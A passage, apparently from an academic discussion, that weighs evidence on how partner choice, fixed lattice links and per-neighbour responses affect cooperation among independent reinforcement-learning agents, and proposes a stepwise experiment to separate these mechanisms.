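This objection is largely right, and the experiments' controls strengthen it. The studies of pairs mostly compare partner choice with random pairing, which removes lasting partnerships as well as choice. An agent on a lattice has lasting partners but no choice, so neither condition matches its situation. The rewiring study by Leung and colleagues includes a fixed network, but its agents copied their actions from neighbours. Leung and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder to maintain when agents learn their actions instead, because one defector can exploit many neighbours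 at once.

Supporters of the first view could also cite the partner-choice results as evidence. The rule for calculating rewards stayed the same, but leaving a partner changed which action earned more over time, and agents chose that action.

The results show that independent learners with small tables and purely local rewards can reach high cooperation in a large group. Russell and colleagues' agents had tables with seven rows, no information about strangers and no reward but their own payoff. Agents with only their own experience could choose their partners freely but still mostly failed to cooperate. Being able to avoid defectors was not enough when they had too little information to find cooperators.

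An experiment on Ku and colleagues' lattice could separate the effects of these mechanisms by adding them one at a time. It would first keep every link fixed but let agents act separately towards each neighbour, using a table that records both players' last actions. If cooperation became nearly complete, the missing mechanism would be the ability to respond to each neighbour individually, which doesn't require changing links. If it did not, the experiment would next let agents cut links, and then show them how possible new neighbours had behaved.
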